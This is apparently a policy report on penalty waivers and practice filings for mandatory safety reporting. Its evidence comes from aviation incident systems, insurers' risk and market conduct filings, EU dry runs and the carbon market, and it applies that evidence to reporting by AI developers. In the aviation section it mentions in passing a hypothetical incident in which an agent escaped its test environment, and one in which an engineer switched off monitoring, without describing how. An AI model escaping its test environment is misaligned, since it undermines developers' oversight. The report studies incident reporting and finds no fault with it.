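Once NASA has removed the names from an ASRS report, nobody can use it to retrain the pilot who filed it or fix the procedure at that pilot's airline. The Aviation Safety Action Program, which the FAA set up in the 1990s, keeps the reporter's identity within a small group so that someone can act on the report.

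Each programme is based on an agreement between an airline, the FAA and usually a union. An employee reports to a committee with one member from each party, and the members must all agree on whether to accept the report. Under the FAA's guidance, Advisory Circular 120-66B, the committee was to reject reports that involved crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsification or an intentional disregard for safety. Employees generally had to file within 24 hours of learning of the event.

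If the committee accepts a report, it looks for the cause and may require the employee to take extra training. An employee who refuses can lose the protection. Under the 2002 guidance, the treatment also depended on whether the FAA had other evidence of the event. If the report was the only evidence, the FAA took no action against the employee, and the committee could accept the report even if it was late. Otherwise, the FAA could still send a warning letter or something similar, but could not impose a fine or suspension. The FAA therefore gave the most generous terms to people who could most easily have kept silent, in line with Kaplow and Shavell's model.

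In a 2009 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that poor guidance from the FAA had allowed airlines to use the programme inconsistently and had left it open to abuse. He also found that the FAA couldn't compile the reports nationally to look for trends, so it was largely failing to use the information employees gave their airlines.

### Denmark makes reporting compulsory

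American pilots don't have to report to ASRS. Denmark made reporting mandatory in 2001, under a law that also made it confidential and non-punitive. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, a group of airlines, regulators and other aviation bodies, describes how the law works. A controller or pilot who reports within 72 hours is safe from prosecution and discipline over the event, unless it involved an accident, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse. People who fail to report can be fined, as can officials who breach confidentiality.

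Naviair, the Danish air traffic control provider, received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

Danish airspace cannot have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting more. It is harder to say why they did, because the law introduced a duty to report, a fine for not reporting, protection for reporters and confidentiality all at once, and any one of these might have had a large effect. The Danish figures are strong evidence for the combination that supporters of permanent protection want. They are little help in judging a waiver without a duty to report, and they do not support waiving the fine for not reporting.

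A more modest example is the rise in recorded errors, mentioned earlier, after the FAA introduced non-punitive reporting for American controllers. The total rose by 53%, while errors that equipment detected automatically rose by 39%, according to Jansen (2013). If actual errors elsewhere also rose by 39%, better reporting could explain a little over a quarter of the total increase. This estimate is rough because errors near airports may have followed a different trend from errors at high altitude.

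### When an airline reports itself

These programmes all protect individuals, but the FAA also has a voluntary disclosure programme for companies, which is closer to what the White House task force has proposed for AI developers. An airline that inadvertently breaks a safety rule can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and puts a lasting fix in place.

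In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the bodies of 46 Boeing 737s, which had made nearly 60,000 flights since the inspections fell due. The rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft until it had inspected them. It kept flying them for about another week, on 1,451 more flights, and an FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure anyway. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in six.

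The public learned about this because two FAA inspectors complained and Congress held hearings in April 2008. The FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine the month before, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The inspector general concluded that the FAA office responsible for Southwest had become too close to the airline. The office had repeatedly accepted disclosures of missed inspections without making sure that the airline had fixed the cause.

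Southwest's disclosure was accurate, but the FAA gave the airline the reward for reporting without enforcing the conditions. A waiver that depends on a company fixing the problem needs an official who will check the fix and withdraw the waiver if the company hasn't made it. That may be difficult for an official who deals with the same company every week. The risk is greater with a company than with a pilot, because a large airline, unlike most pilots, has a continuing relationship with its regulator.

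Defenders of voluntary reporting replied that this was a failure of one office. An independent panel that the transportation secretary appointed after the hearings advised the FAA to keep its voluntary programmes, because they produced information that inspections would miss. The FAA kept the disclosure programme and required more senior people to be involved in each case. The inspector general reviewed the programme again in 2014 and found that the FAA still didn't make sure that airlines had identified root causes, and still made little use of the disclosures to find risks across the industry. The second finding matters for the panel's argument, because the extra information justifies waiving penalties only if someone analyses it.

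Failing to act on safety data can be fatal. In January 2025 an airliner and a military helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reported that the FAA already had data on dozens of incidents there that experts considered a clear safety concern. More candid reporting would not have helped, because the FAA wasn't acting on the data it had.

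One partial answer is to investigate individual reports without waiting for a pattern to emerge. Since 2010, American operators have had to notify the National Transportation Safety Board of certain alerts from the equipment that warns pilots of an imminent collision. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* observed early signs that the board's investigations reduced local risks quickly, while analysis of large pools of voluntary data could take years to improve the whole system.

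### How far this applies to AI

The biggest difference between aviation and AI is probably who else knows about an incident. A near collision usually has witnesses in two aircraft and a controller watching on radar. Bond said that an observer or third party had reported six out of ten human-error incidents in ASRS. A pilot therefore has a selfish reason to file, since someone else may report the event and filing does her no harm. An AI developer may hold every record of an internal test that went badly, so it has less need of the same waiver and should file fewer reports.

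The evidence from aviation therefore applies better to incidents that cross a company's boundary, such as break-ins, than to incidents that stay inside the company, which are the ones regulators know least about.

Pilots also have a personal interest in safety because they are in the aircraft. AI engineers may care just as much about preventing harm, but their own mistakes rarely put them in physical danger. That danger probably gives pilots a motive to report that is unrelated to penalties, which is another reason to expect a weaker response from AI companies.

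The best results in aviation come from protecting individuals, whose careers may depend on a licence that the government can suspend. AI engineers have no such licence. The engineer who switched off the monitoring has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator, so a federal waiver for the company might not protect her. An agreement like those behind the Aviation Safety Action Program could help if the company also promised not to punish her for an honest mistake. But a union usually holds the third seat on an airline's committee, and most AI engineers don't have a union.

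Companies can also respond to incentives, and Southwest did come forward. But the evidence for protecting companies is weaker than for protecting pilots, and it includes the clearest case of abuse. People who cite ASRS in support of relief for AI developers are relying on a system built for individuals such as pilots, not for companies.

Keeping reports anonymous would also be harder. Thousands of American pilots fly similar aircraft on similar routes, so a report without a name could have come from many of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the methods described in a detailed account of how an agent escaped its test environment might be enough to identify the developer. Cutting those details could remove what other companies need to learn. With so few companies, there would also be fewer reports, and ASRS depends on large numbers of them to spot trends.

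Aviation's main protections are permanent, which also limits the comparison. Pilots have had decades to see that NASA keeps its promise. By 1980 it had received more than 17,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality, and that record encouraged more people to file. A one-year AI waiver would end before companies had much chance to test it. The 1968 study shows that people may respond quickly even to a temporary promise, but that promise covered everyone involved and came from the only agency that could punish them under aviation rules. No single agency can promise an AI developer the same protection.

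The FAA's experience in 1975 and 1976 is probably the part of the aviation evidence that applies best to AI. The FAA offered leniency to people who distrusted it and received very few reports, then did much better once the reports went to an agency that couldn't punish anyone. The White House task force's change of course gives AI companies similar reason to be cautious. If the officials who decide on enforcement also receive the reports, even a very generous waiver may bring in few of them.

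## Do practice filings improve quality? Evidence from insurers' risk self-assessments

Since 2015, a growing number of American states have required large insurers to send their regulator a yearly report on the risks that could ruin them. In the three years before that, insurers could submit practice reports. Regulators commented on these but couldn't fine an insurer for a poor one, because the rule wasn't yet in force. If companies write better reports after getting comments on a practice version, the improvement should be visible in the insurers' reports. These reports also resemble an AI developer's capability report more closely than a pilot's report does, because the company describes its own risks and explains how it manages them.

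### What insurers have to assess

The requirement goes back to the 2008 financial crisis, when high-risk investments at a London subsidiary got the insurance group AIG into severe difficulty. The subsidiary wasn't an insurer, and state regulators realised they needed a better view of whole groups as well as of the insurers in them. In November 2011 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, introduced the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA).

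According to NAIC's overview of the rule, *Own Risk and Solvency Assessment*, an insurer must identify its key risks and how it manages them, measure those risks, and compare the capital it needs to cover them with the capital it has. The rule applies to insurers with more than $500 million in annual premiums and groups with more than $1 billion. They must repeat the assessment at least once a year and send the regulator a three-section summary.

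An insurer with many customers on the Florida coast might state in the first section, which describes how it manages risk, that it will not risk losing more than 10% of its capital to a single hurricane. In the second, which measures its exposure in normal and stressed conditions, it might estimate that a severe hurricane would cost it 8% of its capital. In the third, it would show how much capital the whole group needs for hurricanes and its other risks, and whether the group's capital will last for the length of its business plan, which regulators call the prospective assessment.

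The self-assessment report has no standard form. NAIC's manual (2022) lets each insurer choose its own methods, but the content has to be consistent with what the company tells its senior management or board. The chief risk officer or a similar executive must sign the report.

The main reader is the insurance commissioner of the group's lead state, whose department receives the report and uses it to plan examinations. The American Academy of Actuaries' *ORSA and the Regulator* (2016) suggests that regulators also compare an insurer's list of key risks with those of similar companies to find risks it has left out. Insurers file about 300 reports a year.

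The public never sees insurers' ORSA reports. NAIC's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Model Act* (2012), the template for state laws, exempts the reports from public records requests and subpoenas and bars their use as evidence in private lawsuits. These protections from competitors and plaintiffs do not expire, but the commissioner may use a report in a case against the insurer and may share it with other regulators who agree in writing to keep it confidential.

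The Act sets a fine for each day a report is late and leaves the amount to the states. It sets no separate fine for a bad report, but Denise Tessier, a regulatory consultant writing in PropertyCasualty360, expected an inadequate one to lead to a targeted examination. Milliman's *One year to go* (2014), a paper by an actuarial consultancy, adds that the NAIC eventually wanted to base the frequency and depth of examinations on how well an insurer did. Insurers therefore had a reason other than fines to write a good report.

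### Three rounds of practice

More than a dozen insurers volunteered for the first pilot in 2012. Regulators reviewed each report over two days, under a confidentiality agreement. They then spoke to the companies on a private call and published general comments without naming any company.

According to ThinkAdvisor's *ORSA subgroup recommends 2013 pilot project* (2012), regulators judged nine of the 14 reports complete, although six of those nine had some data blacked out. Two insurers sent only a framework, in effect an outline, and the other three left out whole sections.

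| Pilot | Filings | Share of all reports expected nationally | Regulators' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 | 5% | Nine complete, five incomplete |
| 2013 | 22 | 8% | Three needed material improvement |
| 2014 | 28 | 10% | Generally in compliance |

The shares in the table use the estimates of expected reports in PwC's *NAIC ORSA Pilot Feedback* (2015). Counts of filings vary slightly between sources. Harman's *NAIC Panel Seeking to Attract More Groups, Insurers in Third ORSA Pilot* (2014) reported 13 participants in the first year and four inadequate filings in the second. On either count, the second round looks much better than the first. According to *NAIC Report* by Campbell, Groll and colleagues (2015), regulators said after the third round that quality had risen every year.

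Much of the feedback asked insurers to replace assurances with facts. Some of the 2012 reports said "we have risk limits" without saying what the limits were, which left regulators with nothing to compare losses against. If the Florida insurer states a limit of 10% and later loses 15% to a hurricane, the regulator knows that something went wrong and can ask what the company did about it. The regulators wanted only the limits for the most important risks.

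They also found that some insurers hadn't quantified certain risks, particularly operational ones such as failures of systems or staff. Others stated how much capital they needed without properly documenting how they had arrived at the figure.

The regulators also learned from the first pilot. Afterwards they recommended that every report identify its accounting basis and summarise what had changed since the year before, and both are now in the manual. Most of their other comments remained optional. Milliman notes that regulators described these as points insurers "may choose to consider", and called the approach "comment but don't codify". The regulators wanted to keep the report flexible, and once turned down a request from the life insurers' trade association to add a type of risk to the manual's list.

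### Who took part and on what terms

The companies that volunteered were probably better prepared than the rest, as both PwC and Milliman warned at the time. Only 5% of life insurers in a 2013 Milliman survey considered themselves ready for ORSA, and the others had little reason to show a regulator how far behind they were.

Regulators also tightened the terms for the second pilot, in 2013, asking insurers to volunteer only if they would submit a complete report with real data and no redactions. Only three of the 14 reports from the first pilot, in 2012, would have met that condition. Some of the other 11 insurers may have later produced full reports, but any that were unwilling or unable to do so had to stay out of the second pilot. Their absence would have raised the average quality even if no insurer's report had improved.

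A change in the mix of companies could raise the share of acceptable reports even if no insurer improved. Suppose that well-prepared insurers have a 90% chance of filing an acceptable report and the others have a 50% chance, in both years. If five of the 14 insurers in 2012 were well prepared, regulators would expect to accept 5 × 0.9 + 9 × 0.5 = 9 reports, the number they judged complete. If 20 of the 22 insurers in 2013 were well prepared, they would expect to accept 20 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 19, the number that didn't need material improvement. The mix would have had to change a great deal to produce the whole result, so some of the improvement was probably real, but the published totals aren't enough to determine how much.

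The two totals also measure slightly different things. In 2012 the regulators counted complete reports, which could still be weak, and in 2013 they counted reports that needed material improvement. PwC expected regulators to become more demanding over time, so that work worth a B+ one year would have to improve to earn a B+ the next. If regulators did become more demanding, the published judgements understate the improvement.

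Some insurers took part more than once, which allows a slightly better comparison. EisnerAmper's *The Continuing Challenges with ORSA* (2014), an accounting firm's summary of an NAIC presentation, reports that insurers filing for the second time improved on their earlier reports, as one would expect if practice helps. But first-time participants in 2013 also met the key requirements and were generally better, although they had no earlier filing of their own to learn from.

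The newcomers may have read the comments that regulators published after the first round, or benefited from another year to prepare. According to Harman, regulators partly credited more discussion with companies while the companies were writing their reports. If published comments and discussion explain most of the improvement, a regulator could get much of the benefit of a dry run without requiring one of every company. It could review a few drafts, publish what was wrong with them and answer questions.

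Most insurers had no practice. The three practice rounds produced 64 filings, and regulators expected about 273 official reports. Even if no insurer had taken part twice, more than three-quarters of those due to file would have been doing so for the first time. In principle, these first-time filers could have served as a comparison group when the official reports came in.

### The first official filings

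By May 2016, Elisabetta Russo, the NAIC's adviser on risk management, had read 70 of the roughly 200 official reports that regulators had received. Carrier Management (2016), a trade publication, reported her view that many lacked key elements, mainly a description of the company's business strategy and an analysis of its future risks.

She had read about 100 by the time she gave a fuller account to actuaries later that year. Schlinsog, Ahrens and Russo (2016), in *Lessons From ORSA Implementation*, say that insurers generally followed the structure set out in the manual but that the content was often thin. Regulators had been pointing out several of the gaps since the first pilot.

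| Subject | Comments on the 2012 and 2013 pilots | Comments on the 2014 pilot | First official filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk limits | Give the actual limits | State and explain a limit for each key risk | Some key risks had no limit |
| Capital | Explain how the company derived the figure | Justify the method used for each risk | No figure for some key risks |
| Stress tests | Test several shocks at once | Explain the choice of scenarios | Mostly one shock at a time |
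| Pay | Explain how pay depends on managing risk | Tie pay to risk management goals | No information on the pay of those responsible for risks |

The table may understate how effective the pilots were. Some of the 2014 comments were praise for what insurers already did well, and the notes on the official filings describe general tendencies, so individual companies may have followed all the advice. Most of the insurers that filed official reports had never received comments of their own.

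Even so, a misunderstanding about optional advice does not easily explain the missing prospective assessments. The manual includes the prospective assessment in the title of the third section, and after the last pilot PwC had identified that section as the one with the most room for improvement. A year later, Schlinsog and colleagues found that official reports often had no prospective assessment.

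Timing may explain part of this. The third pilot ran from October 2014 to June 2015, according to a law firm's summary, Colodny Fass' *NAIC Completes Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Pilot Project* (2015). Regulators published their observations in July, by far the most detailed of the three rounds, and most states wanted the first official report by the end of the year. Insurers therefore had less than six months to act on the comments, and a company that needs to build a new capital model may well take longer.

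Schlinsog and colleagues rated the 2016 reports above both the 2015 reports and the 2014 pilots. This is more convincing than the improvement between pilots, because selection works in the opposite direction. The official reports came from every insurer the rule covered, including those that had never volunteered, yet the 2016 reports were still rated above the pilots, which probably came from a stronger group. This suggests that insurers kept learning after the rule took effect, while the late-filing fine was in force and regulators were still giving comments, but it doesn't show whether the pilots gave them a useful start.

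To test whether practice filings improve quality, researchers would have to compare the official reports of insurers that had practised with those of similar insurers that hadn't. Schlinsog and colleagues instead compare reports by type of business, and find that health insurers did worse than life and property insurers.

The confidentiality promises that attracted volunteers also made such a study harder. In 2013 insurers sent their reports to Texas, which received them under its powers to examine insurers so that the state's confidentiality rules for examinations would apply (Colodny Fass, 2013). Texas then passed copies to the other reviewers. ThinkAdvisor's *2013 ORSA pilot accepting volunteer insurers* (2013) reports that those copies were due to be destroyed around the end of the year. Those reviewers would then have had no 2013 draft to compare with an insurer's first official report.

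Some weaknesses lasted much longer than the pilots. Regulators asked insurers to explain their capital figures in 2012 and are still clarifying what they expect. The NAIC expects to update its manual in December 2026, and a major part of the update concerns how each type of risk contributes to an insurer's total need for capital.

### The European dry run of 2024

A larger and more recent exercise has the advantage that software checked the submissions. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, so that supervisors can see, for example, how many banks depend on the same cloud provider. The requirement took effect on 17 January 2025. In April 2024, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities launched a dry run in which firms could submit their registers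 early. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), a legal news site, the dry run was meant to help firms improve their data quality and to test the reporting process under realistic conditions.

Altogether 1,039 firms took part, and 947 of their registers passed the initial technical checks. PostTrade 360, a financial news site, reported that only 6.5% of those 947 passed all 116 data quality checks. Half of the rest failed fewer than five. The authorities concluded that registers of sufficient quality were "not out of reach" for 2025.

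A register had to pass all 116 checks to count as a pass, so the 6.5% pass rate can make the registers look worse than they were. If each check had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, only about 6.5% of registers would pass them all. The actual errors were less evenly spread than this, since about half of the imperfect registers failed five checks or more. Still, many firms were a few corrections away from a clean register, and they learned from the dry run which corrections to make.

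It is hard to say whether the dry run improved firms' official filings. The first official collection took place in early 2025, and AFME, a trade association for banks and other firms in Europe's financial markets, says its members faced a range of problems that burdened them significantly. It attributes many of these to submitting a register for the first time. Firms that took part in the dry run already had some practice, but the dry run accepted partial registers and the official collection did not, so a firm could have practised only the easier parts.

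Comparing pass rates between the two would also be misleading. In the official collection, a firm that leaves out mandatory data is asked to submit its register again, so the final registers are better partly because the system rejects bad ones. Automatic rejection may be an easier way to get complete forms than a year of practice, at least where a computer can recognise the mistake. It could catch a missing date or blank field in an AI developer's report, but not a badly designed test of whether a model can help make a weapon.

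DORA also requires firms to report major technology incidents, which the dry run didn't cover. About 15% of the major incidents that firms notified in 2025 had no final report by the cutoff date for the authorities' analysis, according to the law firm Pillsbury, though some of those reports may not have been due yet. Firms' cost figures were particularly poor. In response, the authorities plan to introduce a reporting tool that checks entries automatically and gives feedback. Practice with one kind of report evidently didn't prevent problems with another, which matters for AI because the new laws call for both incident and capability reports from developers.

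### Machine-readable financial statements

American securities regulation offers a different kind of test, in which the filings were official from the start but mistakes carried less liability at first. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring listed companies to file a version of their financial statements with a machine-readable label on each figure. The labels let investors compare the profits of thousands of companies without typing in any numbers.

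The SEC limited each company's liability for errors in this version during the company's first 24 months, provided the company had tried in good faith to comply and corrected errors promptly once it knew about them. The ordinary version of the same statements remained subject to full liability. This separated honest reporting mistakes from the conduct behind the report more clearly than most waivers do, giving some protection to a company that mislabeled its profits but none to one that lied about them.

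Early filings in XBRL, the labelling language, contained thousands of errors. *XBRL Mandate* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) found that errors per filing fell as companies gained experience. The limit on liability covered every company's first two years, so at least the early part of this learning took place under reduced liability. Companies can evidently get better at a technical task without the full threat of a lawsuit.

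Their result doesn't show whether the limit caused the improvement or what happened to errors after the limit ended. Companies might have learned just as fast, or faster, with full liability from the first day. The SEC phased companies in by size, in three groups a year apart, so for a while the largest had lost their protection while smaller ones still had it. This allows a better before-and-after comparison than a waiver that ends for everyone on the same date. But large companies have more accountants than small ones. Each company also had to label its footnotes in much more detail from its second year, so errors could have risen simply because there was more to label.

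### What reviewers could and couldn't see

All three cases measure quality, not candour, though the two can be hard to tell apart. An insurer might write "we have risk limits" because nobody told it to give the numbers, in which case a comment should fix the problem. It might also prefer not to state a limit that a regulator could later hold it to. Limits were still missing from the official reports, which would fit the second explanation, but would also fit an insurer that had never set a limit. The data blacked out in 2012 are equally ambiguous. Those insurers showed what type of information they would include in an official report, so they may only have been hiding trade secrets from outside reviewers.

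The pilots also did not settle insurers' worries about confidentiality. Campbell and colleagues report that in August 2015 the industry was still pressing for every state to protect the reports as strongly as the model law does. Insurers had seen three rounds of practice filings by then, but they were worried about what would happen to the official ones.

Schlinsog and colleagues warn that the quality of the information in an insurer's report didn't always reflect how well developed its risk management was, and they recommend talking to the insurer as well as reading the report. The same caution would apply to AI developers, because a good compliance department could write a report that gives the wrong impression of the company.

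Practice filings probably help companies include the right sections, use the right format and understand what the regulator wants. The evidence is suggestive, since none of the three cases compares similar companies with and without practice. There is much less reason to expect practice filings to produce figures that companies find hard to calculate or would rather not commit to. For an AI developer, the equivalent of an insurer's risk limit is the test result at which it would refuse to release a model. After a practice filing, the developer's report would probably have a section on this threshold, but the regulator might have to make the number compulsory to get it.

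## Do first filings become the standard? Evidence from insurers' market conduct statements

Opponents of a waiver fear that a thin early filing will become an anchor for later filings and judgements. This can happen in three ways. Companies may copy the early filing's format and repeat its omissions. Regulators may judge later figures against the early ones, so a developer that reports a terrible first year can look good in the second without being safe. Finally, an omission that the regulator tolerated once can become a precedent, and a developer that left out its internal test results one year will ask why it has to include them the next.

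In 2002 a few US states tried out a yearly report on how insurers treat their customers, the Market Conduct Annual Statement (MCAS), which insurers still file. Its data are mostly counts, so they are easier to compare over time than the risk self-assessments. However, the pilot tested the reporting form and did not waive penalties. According to PropertyCasualty360's *NAIC Launches Market Conduct Pilot* (2002), regulators planned to look for patterns in the data that might justify investigating an insurer. The history of the MCAS can therefore show how early filings shape later ones, but not what waiving penalties adds.

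### How regulators use the statements

A car insurer reports how many claims it opened and closed in each state during the year, how many it paid and how long it took. It also reports lawsuits, complaints it received directly, and policies it cancelled or declined to renew. Regulators turn these counts into ratios, using the formulas in the NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Ratios 2026* (2025), so they can compare large insurers with small ones.

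Suppose a car insurer paid 800 claims and closed 200 without paying, leaving 20% unpaid. That would have been normal in Wisconsin in 2007, when the state average for car insurance was 19.6%. But if the insurer also took more than 60 days to pay 45% of the claims it settled, the regulator would probably have taken a closer look, because the average was 14.2% and only nine of the 169 car insurers that filed were above 40%. The Wisconsin figures come from the Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *2007 Property & Casualty Market Conduct Annual Statement* (2008), which describes the aim as finding companies "outside normal ranges". It also warns that the averages are not standards and don't establish whether a company complied with the law.

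Regulators compare each insurer with others in the same year, so the first year's numbers don't remain the baseline. In Wisconsin, the average share of car insurance claims paid after 60 days had risen to 16.9% by 2017, according to the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance's *2017 Property & Casualty Market Conduct Annual Statement* (2018). An insurer that stayed at 16% for the whole decade would have gone from worse than average to better than average. Using a yearly average prevents a bad first year from setting the standard permanently, but lets the standard slip when the whole industry gets slower. It would work less well for frontier AI, which has too few developers for an average to mean much.

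### From pilot to mandatory filing

Regulators planned a pilot in 12 states but launched it in nine. Life insurers went first and had 90 days to respond. Property and casualty insurers followed in 2003.

The early data had predictable problems. ThinkAdvisor's *NAIC Analyzes Market Conduct Data* (2003) reported that life insurers differed widely in how often they replaced a customer's old policy with a new one, but that Sue Stead, the Ohio regulator in charge, cautioned that companies might be defining a replacement differently. Insurance Journal reported that regulators found "data integrity issues" in 100 pieces of information when 293 property and casualty companies filed in Ohio.

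Insurers complained about the cost of the first property and casualty round, which an informal survey by their trade associations put at between $9.7 million and $24.2 million. The associations also wanted to know whether the data had revealed anything that regulators couldn't have learned from their complaint files (Claims Journal, *Insurers Urge NAIC to Openly Discuss Market Conduct Pilot Project*, 2003), which was a fair question to ask of a pilot. Regulators disputed the survey's size and methods and went ahead with a second round, which was due in spring 2005.

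Insurance Journal's *More States Join Centralized Insurer Market Conduct Exam Initiative* (2007) dates the vote to make the MCAS permanent to 2004, before insurers had to file their second-round data. Regulators therefore decided to keep the system before they could see whether the second round had fixed the errors in the first. A trial meant to inform a permanent rule can easily become the rule this way, because the people running it have already built the form and the companies have programmed their computers.

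The filing then spread slowly, from life insurance and annuities in eight states, by the NAIC's count, to 13 types of insurance in 51 jurisdictions for 2024. The totals in NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement* (2025) add up to about 43,000 filings for that year. Each state requires the data under its own law, and a few gaps remain. In Tennessee, for example, health insurers file voluntarily because the commissioner has no power to make them, according to NAIC's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Frequently Asked Questions* (2024).

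### How new products and states join

Regulators add new types of insurance to the statements one or two at a time. They added long-term care in 2014, health in 2017 and, most recently, pet insurance. At least five states should help draft each new form, and they publish drafts every month for insurers and consumer groups to comment on. According to Cooper's *Data Overview*, a presentation by an NAIC manager, a change applies to the following year's data if the drafting group adopts it before June 1 and two higher bodies approve it by the end of the year. For example, a change adopted in May 2026 and approved on time would cover events in 2027, which most insurers would report by April 30, 2028.

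Insurers get nearly two years' notice of new data requirements, so they can collect the data from the start instead of reconstructing it afterwards, which they had complained about during the pilot. A frontier developer would probably release several new models in that time, so AI regulators would need a faster cycle.

New York did not join until the 2025 data year, 23 years after the pilot began. Its regulator gave insurers one extra month, and NAIC's *2025 Market Conduct Annual Statement* (2025), the letter that told companies to file, called this a one-time extension for New York filings only. Companies still had to submit the full data. The extension therefore excused lateness, the mistake a newcomer is most likely to make, without producing incomplete filings that others could copy the next year. It was also modest, since insurers can request up to 56 extra days in any year.

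### The argument over confidentiality

The dispute over cost mostly faded once insurers had built their systems, although it returns when someone proposes a new field. The dispute over confidentiality began before the first filing and hasn't ended.

Insurers feared that competitors would learn their trade secrets and that lawyers would use the data in class actions. Arizona dropped out of the pilot because its public records law kept it from promising to keep the data secret. The remaining states were readier to make that promise, although ThinkAdvisor's *Market Conduct Data Collection Project Is Ready To Go* reported shortly before the launch that one department intended to keep its market conduct information public.

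The biggest fight came in 2008, when Ohio no longer wanted to run the system and the NAIC considered moving the data into insurers' annual financial statements, which are largely public. Six trade groups objected, partly because the data would lose its confidential treatment, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Balk at Conduct Data in Annual Reports* (2008). Kim Holland, Oklahoma's insurance commissioner, said the objection confused her, since states already published all but four of the 14 property and casualty items on their websites.

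State legislators sided with the insurers. Insurance Journal's *Insurance Legislators to Regulators* (2008) describes a resolution in which the legislators' national body, now called the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), gave as a reason for concern that "such data has not before been made public". The legislators were arguing from precedent, treating six years of confidentiality as a reason to keep the data confidential.

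Consumer groups answered that the insurers had no proof for their predictions of harm, and that mortgage lenders had made similar predictions before the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act forced them to publish their data. The consumer groups lost the argument. The NAIC agreed in September 2008 to collect the data centrally but, as ProgramBusiness' *State Insurance Regulators Move Forward on Market Analysis Proposal* notes, it dropped the plan to use the annual statement.

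NCOIL then wrote the insurers' position into a template for state laws. James Seward, a New York senator, proposed a draft in 2009 that shielded the data from subpoenas, public records requests and use as evidence in private lawsuits. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Annual Statement Model Act* (2010) has the same protections in nearly the same words, and NCOIL readopted it in 2015, 2020 and November 2025. Legislators changed other terms, however. A July 2010 version applied to insurers with more than $100,000 in premiums (PropertyCasualty360, 2010), while the current text sets the threshold at $50,000, which Wisconsin was already using for 2007 data.

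The Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, calls the secrecy of the data an "artifact of history" in its *Request for 2023 D Committee Charge to Examine Benefits and Costs* (2022). States collect the data under their powers to examine insurers, and anything they obtain in an examination is confidential. The group argues that states could have published the data if they had used their ordinary powers to collect statistics. It cites Australia, where the government publishes each life insurer's claims records and offers consumers a tool for comparing them.

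The pilot was not the only reason market conduct data stayed confidential. Several states had laws that made it confidential, and Washington's commissioner pointed out in 2008 that legislators would have to amend them, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Consumer Groups Press NAIC to Make Conduct Info Public* (2008). But insurers and legislators kept citing past practice when regulators wanted to change it, so past practice clearly had some influence apart from the laws.

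### What survived and what changed

| Feature | Early version | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios for car and home insurance | Seven in 2007 | The same seven |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly |
| Company-level data | Confidential in most pilot states | Confidential |
| Collection | By each state | Central, through the NAIC |
| Lawsuits over car insurance | Number opened and closed | Also how many ended with something for the customer |
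| Unpaid car insurance claims | One total | Claims below the deductible counted separately |
| Accuracy | Many errors in the pilot | Automatic checks, and two people must vouch for the data |

The format has lasted. When regulators added private flood insurance in 2020, they reused the seven ratios from car and home insurance and added an eighth. The 2026 instructions still illustrate one rule with a claim apparently opened in November 2000.

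Regulators added detail within that format. In 2008 they were discussing 14 items for property and casualty insurance. The 2026 car insurance form, in NAIC's *Private Passenger Auto Data Call & Definitions* (2026), has about 75 numbered items, although some are yes-or-no questions or space for comments. For example, insurers now report how many customers let the company track their driving. Trade groups argued in 2020 against counting claims below the deductible separately, but the form still has that field. A customer with a $500 deductible and $300 of damage gets nothing, and the old total did not distinguish this from a refusal to pay.

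Some omissions lasted a long time. The Center for Economic Justice's *Proposed Revisions to Life, Annuity, Auto and Homeowners MCAS Reporting* (2020) observed that, 18 years after the pilot, regulators still collected no lawsuit data for life insurance and annuities, even though the forms for newer products included it. For car insurance, companies reported how many lawsuits they had closed but not how many ended in the customer's favour. Regulators have since added that figure to the form, but car insurance still has no ratio based on it, although flood insurance does.

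The same letter asked regulators to divide life insurance and annuities into 19 categories, because the average for a broad group could hide problems with one product. The ratios for 2026 still use the same four categories as in 2020. The life insurers' trade association had asked for "a presumption against gathering additional data, at least initially". Such a presumption favors the existing form over any proposed improvement, regardless of how that form came about.

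The history of confidentiality is better evidence of anchoring than the survival of the seven ratios, because people openly cited the old arrangement as a reason to keep it. The ratios' survival alone doesn't prove anchoring, since regulators may have kept them because they work, and keeping a ratio's definition the same makes it possible to track a company over years. For AI, the confidentiality history suggests that regulators could more easily add questions to a thin first form than publish reports they had promised to keep secret.

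### Europe's trial carbon market

Researchers can use the first phase of the EU's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, to measure the effect of a weak baseline. Power stations and factories had to hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and could buy and sell allowances. The fine for each missing allowance was €40 during this trial phase and €100 from 2008, so the EU reduced the penalty during the trial but did not waive it.

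Governments gave out nearly all the allowances for free, based largely on past and expected emissions. But most had no verified figures for individual plants, so they relied on data from the companies, which knew that higher figures could bring them more allowances.

The first verified emissions figures came out in spring 2006. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?*, found that emissions in the first two years were about 3% below the number of allowances. Even a surplus that small leaves companies little reason to pay for allowances. The price was about €30 in April 2006, fell by roughly half within days of the first data, and was almost zero by the end of 2007. Companies generally couldn't save spare allowances for the next phase, so these became worthless once the trial ended.

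A surplus of allowances can mean that governments gave out too many, that companies cut their emissions, or both. Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, estimated what each country would have emitted without the system. They concluded that governments gave out about 280 million too many allowances over the three years, but that the trial still led companies to cut emissions by 247 million tonnes.

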